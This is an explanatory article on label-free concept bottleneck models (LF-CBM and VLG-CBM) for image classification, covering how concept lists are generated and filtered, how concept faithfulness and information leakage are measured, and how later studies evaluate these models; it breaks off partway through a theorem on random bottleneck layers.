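# Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models and VLG-CBM

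## How a label-free concept bottleneck model is built

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an input on a list of named concepts that a person can understand, such as "a red head" or "a long beak", and then computes the class from those scores alone. People can read the scores to see what a decision is based on. They can't do this with an ordinary neural network because its internal values aren't named.

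For some years, training a concept bottleneck model required images that people had labeled for every concept. Lily Weng's group at the University of California San Diego published two methods that avoid this requirement. The Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model (LF-CBM), developed with IBM Research, appeared in 2023, and the Vision-Language-Guided Concept Bottleneck Model (VLG-CBM) followed in 2024. Their usefulness depends on whether a unit named "a red head" responds to red heads, and on whether the concept scores carry hidden information about the answer.

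### The original model and its two costs

The modern version of the idea comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). In its bird classifier, a neural network turns a photograph into a score for each of 112 attributes, such as wing colour or beak shape. A final layer multiplies each score by a weight for each species, adds up the products, and picks the species with the highest total. If a red-headed woodpecker's head is in shadow, the score for "red head" may come out low, and the model may pick a different woodpecker. A birdwatcher who notices can replace that score with a high value, and the final layer recomputes the species. In simulations of such corrections, accuracy rose substantially, though a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes.

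Concept labels take a lot of work to collect, and few datasets have labels comparable to those in CUB, the bird dataset Koh and colleagues used. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and crowd workers with no special knowledge of birds marked each photograph for 312 attributes. The workers sometimes disagreed, with one marking a belly red and another marking it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, gave every bird of the species the same labels, and kept the 112 attributes that were common enough to learn.

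A concept bottleneck can also reduce accuracy. On CUB, a standard network got 17.5% of the birds wrong. The concept model got 19.9% wrong when its two stages were trained together and 24.3% wrong when the concept stage was trained first. But on a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays, the concept models did slightly better than the standard one.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, addressed both problems. They used an existing network, kept frozen, as the backbone, the part that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. For each concept, they took 50 images with the concept and 50 without it, which could come from another dataset, and found the direction in feature space that separates the two groups. An image's concept score is how far its feature vector extends in that direction.

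Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used CLIP to find concept directions without example images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet to place each image close to its text in one vector space. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. CLIP's vector for the word "stripes" can therefore serve as the concept direction, but only if the backbone is CLIP's own image encoder, because another network's features are in a different space. Where the model using concepts was less accurate than the original, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a correction term computed directly from the features,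 which restores most of the accuracy but lets information bypass the bottleneck.

### Writing the concept list

*Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced LF-CBM, which takes concepts from text, works with any backbone, and has no correction term. The first step is to get a list of concepts from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. For each class, GPT-3 lists the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses (a superclass of "dog" is "animal"), with a separate prompt for each. For "scuba diver", the features include a wet suit, flippers and a diving tank. Each prompt includes two worked examples, which stay the same for every dataset. The researchers ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers.

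Five filters clean up the pooled list of concepts. "Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models" traces their effect on a freshly generated list that started with 177 concepts for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck.

| Filter | Removes a concept if | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
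| Similarity to a class | its text similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85 | "a cat", "cars", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Similarity to another concept | its text similarity to a concept already in the list exceeds 0.9 | "a street" (beside "a road"), "the ocean" (beside "the sea") | 154 |
| Presence in the data | its five highest CLIP scores on the training images average below a cutoff | "a mechanic", "passengers", "legs" | 147 |
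| Fit after training | its unit matches CLIP's scores too poorly on held-out images | "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a wheel" | 142 |

The CIFAR-10 model behind the paper's main accuracy figure comes from a different list and has 128 concepts.

The fourth filter tests how strongly CLIP responds to a concept, so it can remove concepts that are present in the images. It removed "legs" for CIFAR-10, although many of the dataset's images show animals. Oikarinen and colleagues note that CLIP scores are lower on such small images, and they set the cutoff at 0.25 for them, compared with 0.28 for larger photographs. The second filter also misses some concepts that are close to class names. The ImageNet model has the concept "a poodle", although toy poodle and miniature poodle are among its classes.

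The filters make the model's explanations more informative but do not improve its accuracy, which was not their purpose. A CIFAR-10 model reached 86.26% accuracy with all five filters and 86.56% with none. In the unfiltered model, the three largest weights for the class "automobile" were on the concepts "cars", "car" and "a car", which only restate the class name. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the filters were also a practical necessity because the unfiltered list of 9,087 concepts was too large to train on with the available machine.

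### Training the concept layer

The second step replaces the human labels. For every training image $x_i$ and every concept $t_j$, CLIP's image encoder $E_I$ and text encoder $E_T$ give a score

$$P_{i,j} = E_I(x_i)\cdot E_T(t_j),$$

and these scores fill a matrix $P$ with a row for each image and a column for each concept. The backbone's feature vector $f(x_i)$ for each image goes into storage as well. This takes most of the computing time, but it has to happen only once per dataset.

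The third step learns the concept bottleneck layer, a matrix $W_c$ that turns a feature vector into concept scores, $f_c(x) = W_c f(x)$. It adapts the method of *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), which names a neuron in a trained network by recording how strongly the neuron responds to each of many images and finding the column of $P$ that best matches those responses. LF-CBM reverses this procedure by fixing each unit's name in advance and training the unit until its responses match the corresponding column.

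What counts as a match matters a great deal. Plain cosine similarity did badly in CLIP-Dissect, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron. The best measure there was not differentiable, meaning that training by gradient descent cannot use it. So Oikarinen and colleagues devised a new one, "cos cubed". Write $q_j$ for the list of unit $j$'s responses to all the training images, and put a bar over a list after shifting and scaling it to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

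$$\mathrm{sim}(t_j, q_j) = \frac{\bar q_j^{\,3}\cdot \bar P_{:,j}^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_j^{\,3}\rVert_2\;\lVert \bar P_{:,j}^{\,3}\rVert_2},$$

where the cube applies to each entry separately. It is still a cosine similarity and still runs from −1 to 1. Training adjusts $W_c$ to make the sum of these similarities over all concepts as large as possible, and stops when the similarity on held-out images begins to fall.

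In a made-up example of what the cube does, the concept is "a red head" and the first of six photographs shows the woodpecker. All rows already have mean 0, and dividing by the standard deviation would not change either measure.

| | Photo 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Cosine with CLIP | Cos cubed with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | | |
| Unit A | 3 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
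| Unit B | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

Unit A responds most to the woodpecker, but its responses to most of the other photographs don't match CLIP's. Unit B agrees with CLIP on four of the six photographs but responds most to the wrong bird. Plain cosine similarity gives B the higher score. After the values are cubed, the woodpecker alone contributes 27 × 27 = 729 of the 775 points in A's dot product, and A scores much higher than B. An odd power also keeps the signs, so a strong negative response isn't counted as a strong positive one.

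Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models tests cos cubed on the output neurons of an ImageNet network, where the right name for each neuron is known. With ImageNet's validation images, the names were correct for 15.9% of neurons using plain cosine, 87.4% using cos cubed, and 95.0% using the non-differentiable measure. The loss of accuracy relative to the non-differentiable measure is acceptable because cos cubed can be used in training.

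Once $W_c$ is trained, the fifth filter drops every concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45, a threshold chosen by hand. A unit that passes agrees with CLIP but may not agree with a person looking at the same picture. "Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models" later uses crowd workers to test agreement with people.

### The sparse final layer

The last step learns the weights $W_F$ that turn concept scores into class scores. The ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, and a person can't follow a sum of 4,505 terms, so most of the weights should be exactly zero. The method for this comes from *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021), which also gives evidence that sparsity helps people predict a network's behavior. Annotators saw five features that a network used for some class, with their weights, and picked which of three images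 they thought the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with a sparse layer and 36% with a dense one, where chance is 33%.

LF-CBM minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{ce}\big(W_F f_c(x_i) + b_F,\; y_i\big) + \lambda\Big[(1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W_F\rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert W_F\rVert_{1,1}\Big].$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the true class $y_i$ a low probability, and $b_F$ is a constant for each class. The bracket is the "elastic net" penalty. Its first part, the sum of the squared weights, shrinks large weights, and its second part, the sum of their absolute values, pushes small ones to zero. Oikarinen and colleagues print the first norm without the square that Wong and colleagues give it, but with $\alpha$ at 0.99 that part has little effect. Oikarinen and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for each dataset so that a class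 keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights.

With the sparse layer in place, a decision breaks down into a short list of contributions. After scaling each concept's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the contribution of concept $j$ to class $i$ for an image $x$ is weight times activation:

$$\mathrm{Contrib}(x, i, j) = W_{F[i,j]}\, f_c(x)_j.$$

If "a red head" has an activation of 3 on our woodpecker and a weight of 0.8 for its species, it adds 2.4 to the class score. If "a rosy breast" has an activation of −1 and a weight of −0.4, it adds 0.4, so the absence of a feature can count in favour of a class. Both concepts appear in the paper's explanation of a correct woodpecker prediction, but the numbers here are invented. The contributions and the constant sum exactly to the class score, but this breakdown doesn't explain how the backbone produced the concept scores.

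### What it costs in accuracy

"Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models" tests the method on five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB, Places365 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and Places365 contains images of scenes such as mountains and ice cream parlours. The backbone is CLIP's image encoder for the two CIFAR datasets, a network trained on birds for CUB, and a network trained on ImageNet for the other two. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures for post-hoc models, and for the standard network on the CIFAR datasets, come from earlier work.

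| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 88.80 | 70.10 | 76.70 | 48.56 | 76.13 |
| Standard network, sparse final layer | 82.96 | 58.34 | 75.96 | 38.46 | 74.35 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 70.50 | 43.20 | 59.60 | – | – |
| Post-hoc CBM with CLIP concepts | 84.50 | 56.00 | – | – | – |
| LF-CBM | 86.40 | 65.13 | 74.31 | 43.68 | 71.95 |
| LF-CBM, dense final layer | 87.50 | 67.93 | 74.25 | 48.25 | 74.09 |
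| LF-CBM, concepts from ConceptNet | 86.30 | 63.62 | 2.19 | 42.49 | 71.52 |

In 2023, LF-CBM was, to its authors' knowledge, the first CBM to work at the scale of ImageNet. Its loss of accuracy there is 4.2 percentage points, or about 2,100 more mistakes on the 50,000 validation images. "Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models" describes the loss of accuracy as small, though some users would disagree. About half of the ImageNet loss remains in the dense version of LF-CBM, whose final layer may use every concept, so that half comes from the concept layer and the other half from sparsity. On Places365, nearly all of the loss comes from sparsity. But the dense model is close to useless as an explanation. In the paper's example, the ten largest contributions account for almost none of the decision, and some 4,500 others make up the rest.

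LF-CBM also beats the standard network with an equally sparse final layer on three of the five datasets, probably because each concept score is a mixture of all the backbone's features. Thirty concept weights can therefore draw on the whole feature vector, instead of only the thirty features available to the same number of weights on raw features.

LF-CBM is more accurate than post-hoc CBMs on both CIFAR datasets. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report post-hoc accuracies of 77.7% with labelled concepts and 83.3% with CLIP concepts on CIFAR-10, and 52.0% and 60.0% on CIFAR-100. LF-CBM's 15-point lead on CUB is mostly an artefact of different backbone accuracies. Both papers report using the same kind of network from the same code library, but the post-hoc paper gives its unmodified accuracy as 61.2% and the LF-CBM paper as 76.7%. Each method loses about 2.4 points relative to its own backbone.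 LF-CBM's result is still notable because it matched the post-hoc model's small loss using concepts written by GPT-3, while the post-hoc model used human-made bird attributes.

The last row of the table shows accuracy when the concepts come from ConceptNet instead of GPT-3. ConceptNet is a public database of everyday facts, such as "a cat has whiskers", and Yuksekgonul and colleagues had taken their concepts from it. It mainly covers common single words, so Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models splits longer class names into parts and looks up "great", "white" and "shark" separately. Replacing GPT-3 with ConceptNet changed accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on four datasets. On CUB, accuracy fell to 2.19% because ConceptNet has nothing useful on bird species such as the groove-billed ani.

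Later methods have improved on these figures. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) report in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* that their method outperforms CLIP-based CBMs without using CLIP, and *AnyBottle* (2026) aims to keep accuracy with far fewer concepts.

### Correcting the model by hand

Because people can read the final layer, they can also correct it. Oikarinen and colleagues sorted mistakes made by their ImageNet model into four kinds. In the first, the image's label is wrong or ambiguous. In the second, the model lacks a concept that would tell two classes apart, as with two species of snake whose patterns are hard to describe in words. In the third, a concept score is wrong, and correcting it by hand can fix the prediction. For example, changing a mistaken score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0 changed one prediction from "poke bonnet", a kind of hat,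 to the correct "strainer". In the fourth, the concept scores look right but the final weights lead to the wrong class.

Their editing study dealt with this last kind. One image showed a hamper, and the model's answer was "shopping basket". Hampers are more often woven, so the authors picked the concept "made of rope or string", raised its weight for "hamper" by an amount $\Delta w$ and lowered its weight for "shopping basket" by the same amount. The size of the change follows from the gap $\Delta a$ between the two class scores, the concept's activation, and a safety margin $b$:

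$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta a + b}{2 f_c(x)_{\text{concept}}}.$$

With a gap of 1.0, a margin of 0.2 and an activation of 3, each weight changes by 0.2. Because the model uses the same weights for every image, "Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models" advises checking each edit on validation data.

They made five such edits, changing 10 of the model's 4.5 million weights. The edits corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong, raising overall validation accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. Accuracy on the 500 validation images in the ten affected classes rose by 4.2 points. The study covers only five edits that had turned out to help, so it shows that useful edits are possible but gives little evidence of how often an attempt succeeds.

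Editing seems to help more when something specific is wrong with the training data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained post-hoc models on deliberately skewed sets, such as one where every picture of a keyboard also had a cat in it. They then asked 30 volunteers to delete concepts that looked out of place, which took about half a minute per model. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting concepts at random lowered it slightly.

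### Limits the authors acknowledge

GPT-3's output varies from run to run and can miss an important concept. Generating a new list for ImageNet barely changed accuracy (71.89% against 71.95%), but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could look quite different. Two equally accurate models may therefore explain the same picture in different terms, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one explanation. "Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models" suggests having a human expert work on the list alongside the language model.

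The method also inherits CLIP's weaknesses. For medical images and other specialised data where concept labels exist, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend the original CBM or the post-hoc version over their own. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had found the same problem with skin lesions, where CLIP is unreliable on terms like "blue whitish veil". Their model used only eight concepts, learned from labelled skin images. It scored 0.947 at telling malignant lesions from benign ones, close to the unmodified network's 0.963, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

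## VLG-CBM and whether concepts mean what their names say

LF-CBM trains each unit to agree with CLIP, so where CLIP is wrong about a picture, the unit learns the mistake. This is a problem of concept faithfulness, the degree to which a unit responds to the concept it is named after. A faithful "red head" unit scores birds with red heads high and birds without them low, whatever their species. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that could explain a decision with "this is an apple because it is red". If the model's "red" unit responds to different apples from the ones a person would call red, the person will misunderstand the decision.

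Faithfulness is different from class accuracy and from plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to people. Suppose a unit named "red head" responds to tree trunks. Most photographs of woodpeckers include a trunk, so the unit scores high on our red-headed woodpecker and the model picks the right species. "Red head" also looks like a sensible reason for that choice. The unit is still unfaithful, because it would score just as high on a brown sparrow if the photograph included a trunk.

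### Where LF-CBM's concept names fail

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) points out that some of LF-CBM's concepts, such as "loud music", aren't visible. A photograph can't show how loud music is, so the unit must respond to something else, perhaps a stage or loudspeakers. LF-CBM's filters can miss such a concept because they test whether CLIP responds to it and whether the unit agrees with CLIP, and both could be responding to a stage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) also found "loud, rasping voice" in the bird model's concept list, along with "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is the hardness of diamond.

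LF-CBM also relies heavily on absent features. In its explanations, a below-average score counts as absence, so a low score for "a red crest" becomes the reason "NOT a red crest". Srivastava and colleagues counted these negative reasons among the five largest contributions to each decision on CUB. Negative reasons made up 6,687 of 28,950 reasons for LF-CBM (23.10%) and 162 for VLG-CBM (0.56%). For one bird, four of LF-CBM's top five reasons were negative, including "NOT a brown and white color scheme".

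These "NOT" reasons are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than "loud music". A bird may really have no red crest, in which case the reason is accurate but uninformative. But a "NOT" reason can also be false, because a below-average score doesn't mean the feature is missing. If most birds in the dataset have black eyes, a black-eyed bird can easily score below average for "black eye".

### How VLG-CBM labels and learns its concepts

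VLG-CBM replaces CLIP's scores with labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks in a picture for matches to a text description and draws a box around each one with a confidence score. CLIP compares the text with the whole picture, while the detector has to locate the feature, so it should be less likely to confuse a red head with a tree trunk.

The method starts as LF-CBM does, with a language model listing visual features for each class. For each training image, the detector then receives the list for that image's class. Boxes with a confidence of 0.15 or less are thrown away, and so are concepts left without a box in any image. The label for image $i$ and concept $j$ is

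$$o_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a remaining box in image } i \text{ shows concept } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

VLG-CBM prompts the detector only with the concepts listed for the image's own class. If "white breast" is on the list for one species but not for another, a white-breasted bird of the second species gets a 0 for it. A label of 0 can therefore mean either that the detector didn't find the concept or that it was never prompted with it.

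VLG-CBM replaces some training images with crops. It crops each of these images to one of its boxes, chosen at random, and sets the label to 1 only for that box's concept. This gives the unit for a red head examples without the rest of the bird. Cropping a fifth of the images made little difference to class accuracy on CUB, but cropping all of them lowered it by more than three points.

The concept layer then learns to predict the labels from the backbone's features. If $g_{ij}$ is the score of unit $j$ for image $i$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability, training minimises the binary cross-entropy

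$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\Big[o_{ij}\log \sigma(g_{ij}) + (1-o_{ij})\log\big(1-\sigma(g_{ij})\big)\Big].$$

When the label is 1, the loss is about 0.1 for a predicted probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a predicted probability of 0.1. Most labels are 0, so a unit could get a fairly low loss by always predicting absence. Srivastava and colleagues reweight the loss to counter this. Finally, they freeze the concept layer, scale its scores, and train a sparse final layer with the same elastic net penalty as in LF-CBM.

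The quality of the labels depends on the detector. Srivastava and colleagues compared its output on CUB with the human labels, averaging over concepts. Recall, the share of present features that it detected, was 0.97. Precision, the share of its detections that were correct, was 0.72, so more than a quarter of the positive labels were wrong. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.15 to 0.20 cut recall to 0.87 but barely changed precision (0.71), which suggests that false detections get about the same confidence scores as true ones. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the human labels, which are the same for every bird of a species.

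Srivastava and colleagues argue that the false detections do little harm. For several units, they show the five images that activate the unit most strongly, and these fit the unit's name. But the top five images don't show how a unit ranks the thousands of others.

The detector doesn't reliably remove concepts that aren't visible in the images either. Debole and colleagues found "a loud, melodious song" and "a trackpad or mouse" in VLG-CBM's concept list for birds. One false box anywhere in the training set is enough for the filter to keep a concept.

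### What crowd workers can judge

Oikarinen and colleagues also ran a large user evaluation of LF-CBM's interpretability, and Srivastava and colleagues followed their approach for VLG-CBM. Srivastava's group showed each of 200 randomly chosen images to three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, along with the top five concepts from VLG-CBM and from LF-CBM. The workers rated which explanation was more reasonable, from 1 (strongly LF-CBM's) to 5 (strongly VLG-CBM's), with 3 as a tie. The average was 3.33, slightly in VLG-CBM's favor.

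The preference is probably real, but workers' answers varied widely. The paper gives a spread of 1.54 beside the average. If that is the standard deviation, it is higher than the 1.41 that would result from workers choosing all five options equally often, so many of them must have strongly preferred LF-CBM's explanation.

This study measures plausibility. A worker who sees a woodpecker and the words "red head" can check that the bird has a red head, but can't check whether the unit responded to the head or to the tree trunk. A system that ignored the model and listed features of the bird in the picture would do very well. The result does count against LF-CBM in one respect, because a concept plainly missing from the picture suggests that the unit is unfaithful, as well as making the explanation unconvincing.

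### Comparing the concepts with human labels

A better test of faithfulness is to compare each unit's scores with human labels over a whole test set. Debole and colleagues, a mostly Italian group that had no part in either method, did this on three datasets:

- **Shapes3d** has computer-generated scenes with one object in a room. There are 42 concepts, such as "azure wall" and "cube shaped object", and the task is to say whether the object is a red pill.
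- **CelebA** has photographs of celebrities. There are 39 concepts, such as "eyeglasses" and "wavy hair", and the task is to predict gender.
- **CUB** has its usual 112 bird attributes and 200 species.

All the models used the datasets' own concepts instead of lists from a language model, so every unit had a human label to match.

Debole and colleagues first compared human labels with machine labels from CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA, a language model that can answer questions about pictures. CLIP gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, so they fitted a cutoff for each concept using some of the human labels, which gave CLIP a small advantage. Each cell shows precision, then recall.

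| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO is excellent on birds and poor on Shapes3d and CelebA. Since the detector must have seen plenty of colours and cubes in training, Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes of Shapes3d are too unlike its training images. On CelebA, part of the problem may be the concepts themselves. "Young" is hard to draw a box around, and "no beard" requires the detector to find something that isn't there.

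The precision of 0.97 on CUB is much higher than the 0.72 in the VLG-CBM paper, and neither paper explains why. Different averaging can't be the whole reason. Both papers average over concepts, and even if Debole and colleagues also averaged in the precision of the "absent" labels, that would raise 0.72 to 0.86 at most. The two groups may have worded the concepts differently or asked the detector about different concepts for each image.

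The second comparison was between the trained units' scores and the human labels. The table also shows each model's F1 score for predicting the class. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect model scores 1. The last column comes from *Concepts Worth Having*, a later paper by some of the same authors that tested the same kinds of model on the same datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Class F1 | Concept score, "AUC(C)" | Concept ROC area, later paper |
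|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | CBM with human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| CelebA | CBM with human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| CUB | CBM with human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

AUC(C) is probably not on the scale that Debole and colleagues describe. They describe it as the area under the ROC curve, averaged over concepts. That area is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Values like 0.25 would mean that the units tend to score images without the concept higher, which is hard to believe. The later paper's ROC areas are mostly well above 0.5, although its class scores are nearly the same.

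The paper mentions no rescaling, and the usual method doesn't reproduce the numbers. It doubles the area and subtracts 1 so that random guessing scores 0, which would turn LF-CBM's 0.45 on CUB into −0.10 instead of 0.25. The numbers would fit the area under a precision–recall curve, where random guessing scores the share of images that have the concept (14% on Shapes3d, 22% on CelebA and 20% on CUB). This explanation is speculative, so the ROC areas are safer to use.

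On either scale, VLG-CBM's concepts are good on CUB and worse than LF-CBM's on the other two datasets. VLG-CBM's advantage in faithfulness therefore depends on whether the detector can recognise the concepts. Class accuracy does not indicate how faithful the concepts are. On CelebA, both label-free models predict gender better than the CBM trained on human labels, but their concepts are far worse. On CUB, LF-CBM's units are no better than guessing, yet the model identifies species about as well as the one trained on human labels.

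The test puts LF-CBM at somewhat of a disadvantage. Every model had to keep the full vocabulary, so LF-CBM couldn't use its fifth filter, which normally drops units that match CLIP poorly. The concept names are also terse, and CLIP may handle names like "all-purpose beak" or "solid belly" poorly. The results apply to cases where a user needs particular concepts, and LF-CBM might do better with concepts selected by its own procedure.

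Debole and colleagues also measured whether each unit tracks one concept or a mixture. They trained a second model to predict the human labels from the units' scores, and recorded how much each unit $i$ contributed to predicting each concept $j$. If $P_{ij}$ is that contribution as a share of the unit's total, and there are $k$ concepts, the unit's disentanglement is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}.$$

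The metric is 1 when a unit helps predict only one concept and 0 when it helps predict all of them equally. On CUB, VLG-CBM averaged 0.60, not far below the 0.75 of the CBM with human labels, while LF-CBM averaged 0.19. On CelebA, VLG-CBM fell to 0.21, and its units for "gray hair" and "pale skin" were among the most mixed. Correcting the "gray hair" score by hand in that model therefore also changes information about other concepts.

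### Adding a few human labels

If machine labels are unreliable and human labels are expensive, a natural compromise is to use a few human labels. *Concepts Worth Having* introduces a model of this kind, VH-CBM. It assumes that CLIP's vector space can be useful even where CLIP's answers about particular concepts are wrong, because similar pictures still lie close together. People label the concepts in a small number of images, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process spreads those labels to nearby images. The influence of one image on another depends on the distance between their vectors $z$ and $z'$:

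$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are fitted to the data. An image far from all the labelled ones gets an uncertain score, and the program uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts people should label next.

The researchers tested VH-CBM with 340 labelled images, using vectors from either CLIP or DINOv3, a vision model trained without text. They added a fourth dataset, of skin lesions, with seven lesion types as the concepts. The table shows areas under the ROC curve for the concepts.

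| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary CBM, 340 labelled images | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| VH-CBM with DINOv3 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

VH-CBM is much better than VLG-CBM on every dataset except CUB, where the detector was already good. On skin lesions, VLG-CBM's concepts are no better than guessing. But much of the improvement comes from having human labels. An ordinary CBM trained on 340 labelled images also beats VLG-CBM on three of the four datasets, and on CelebA it nearly matches VH-CBM. The Gaussian process improves results further on CUB and skin lesions, and it makes the scores better calibrated, meaning that a concept with a predicted probability of 80% is present about 80% of the time.

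Labelling 340 birds for 112 attributes still takes up to 38,000 yes-or-no judgements, although labelling the whole training set would take more than half a million. VH-CBM also has to run CLIP or DINOv3 on every new image, whereas VLG-CBM uses its detector only in training.

### How much wrong labels matter

Human labels contain errors too. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such errors by randomly flipping concept labels before training an ordinary CBM on CUB. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered class accuracy by 16.6 points. Flipping 40% lowered it from 74.3% to 4.0%, while average concept accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 85.4%.

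The average doesn't show that most of the damage was in about 23% of the concepts. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was roughly 40% for those concepts and 99% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the decision were all in the damaged group. Correcting concept scores by hand after training didn't fully repair the model. With every concept set to its true value, the model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy, while the one trained with 40% of labels flipped reached 53.1%. Park and colleagues recommend a training method that makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its weights, but it recovered only about four points at 20% noise.

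The detector gets about 8% of the labels on CUB wrong, according to a rough calculation from the VLG-CBM paper's precision and recall, assuming a fifth of the true labels are positive. Random errors at that rate would lower an ordinary CBM's accuracy by more than ten points, yet VLG-CBM stays within one point of the standard network. The models differ in other ways, but the detector's errors also aren't random. It looks only for concepts listed for the bird's own species, so its errors can correlate with the species. Such errors make a unit less faithful to its named concept without making the species harder to predict.

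## Information leakage and the number of effective concepts

Information leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the class that is not part of the concepts' meaning. It can happen even when a unit responds to the right concept. Suppose the "red head" unit gives every red-headed woodpecker a score of 3, every other red-headed bird a 2, and all remaining birds a 0. The unit is faithful, since it ranks all red heads above all other heads. But the final layer can use the difference between 3 and 2 to pick out the woodpecker, and a person who reads "red head" in the explanation won't know this.

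### Irrelevant concepts that predict the answer

Margeloiu and colleagues reported leakage in 2021 and blamed it on training the concept stage and the class stage together. They suggested training the concept stage first, without regard to the classes. Later that year, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this isn't enough. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were absent from every image and the true concept labels couldn't help distinguish odd from even. The model still reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

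The extra information came from the exact scores. A unit's probability for "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it also reflects what the image looks like in general. Rounding the scores to yes or no does not fully prevent leakage, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal of information about the images.

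Information leakage grows with the number of concepts. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classified the birds in CUB using CLIP's similarity scores between each photograph and a list of phrases. The researchers compared bird features written by GPT-3 with random strings of one to five English words. With 512 phrases, the random words did as well as the features. With 256 they were still competitive, but with 64 their accuracy dropped sharply. This is probably because CLIP's vectors for random phrases are nearly at right angles to one another. If there are as many phrases as entries in the image vector, the scores are the image vector in different coordinates, and hardly any information is lost.

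### Why a random layer can work

Srivastava and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Let $z$ be the backbone's feature vector, with $d$ entries, and let the concept layer $W_c$ have $k$ rows of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. This is a random bottleneck, whose units have no meaning at all. Now take any linear classifier $f(z) = w^\top z + b$ that reads the features directly. If a linear final layer on the random scores imitates $f$ as well as it can, its expected squared error $E(k)$ satisfies

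$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert_2^2, & k<d,\\[4pt] 0, & k\ge d,\end{cases}$$

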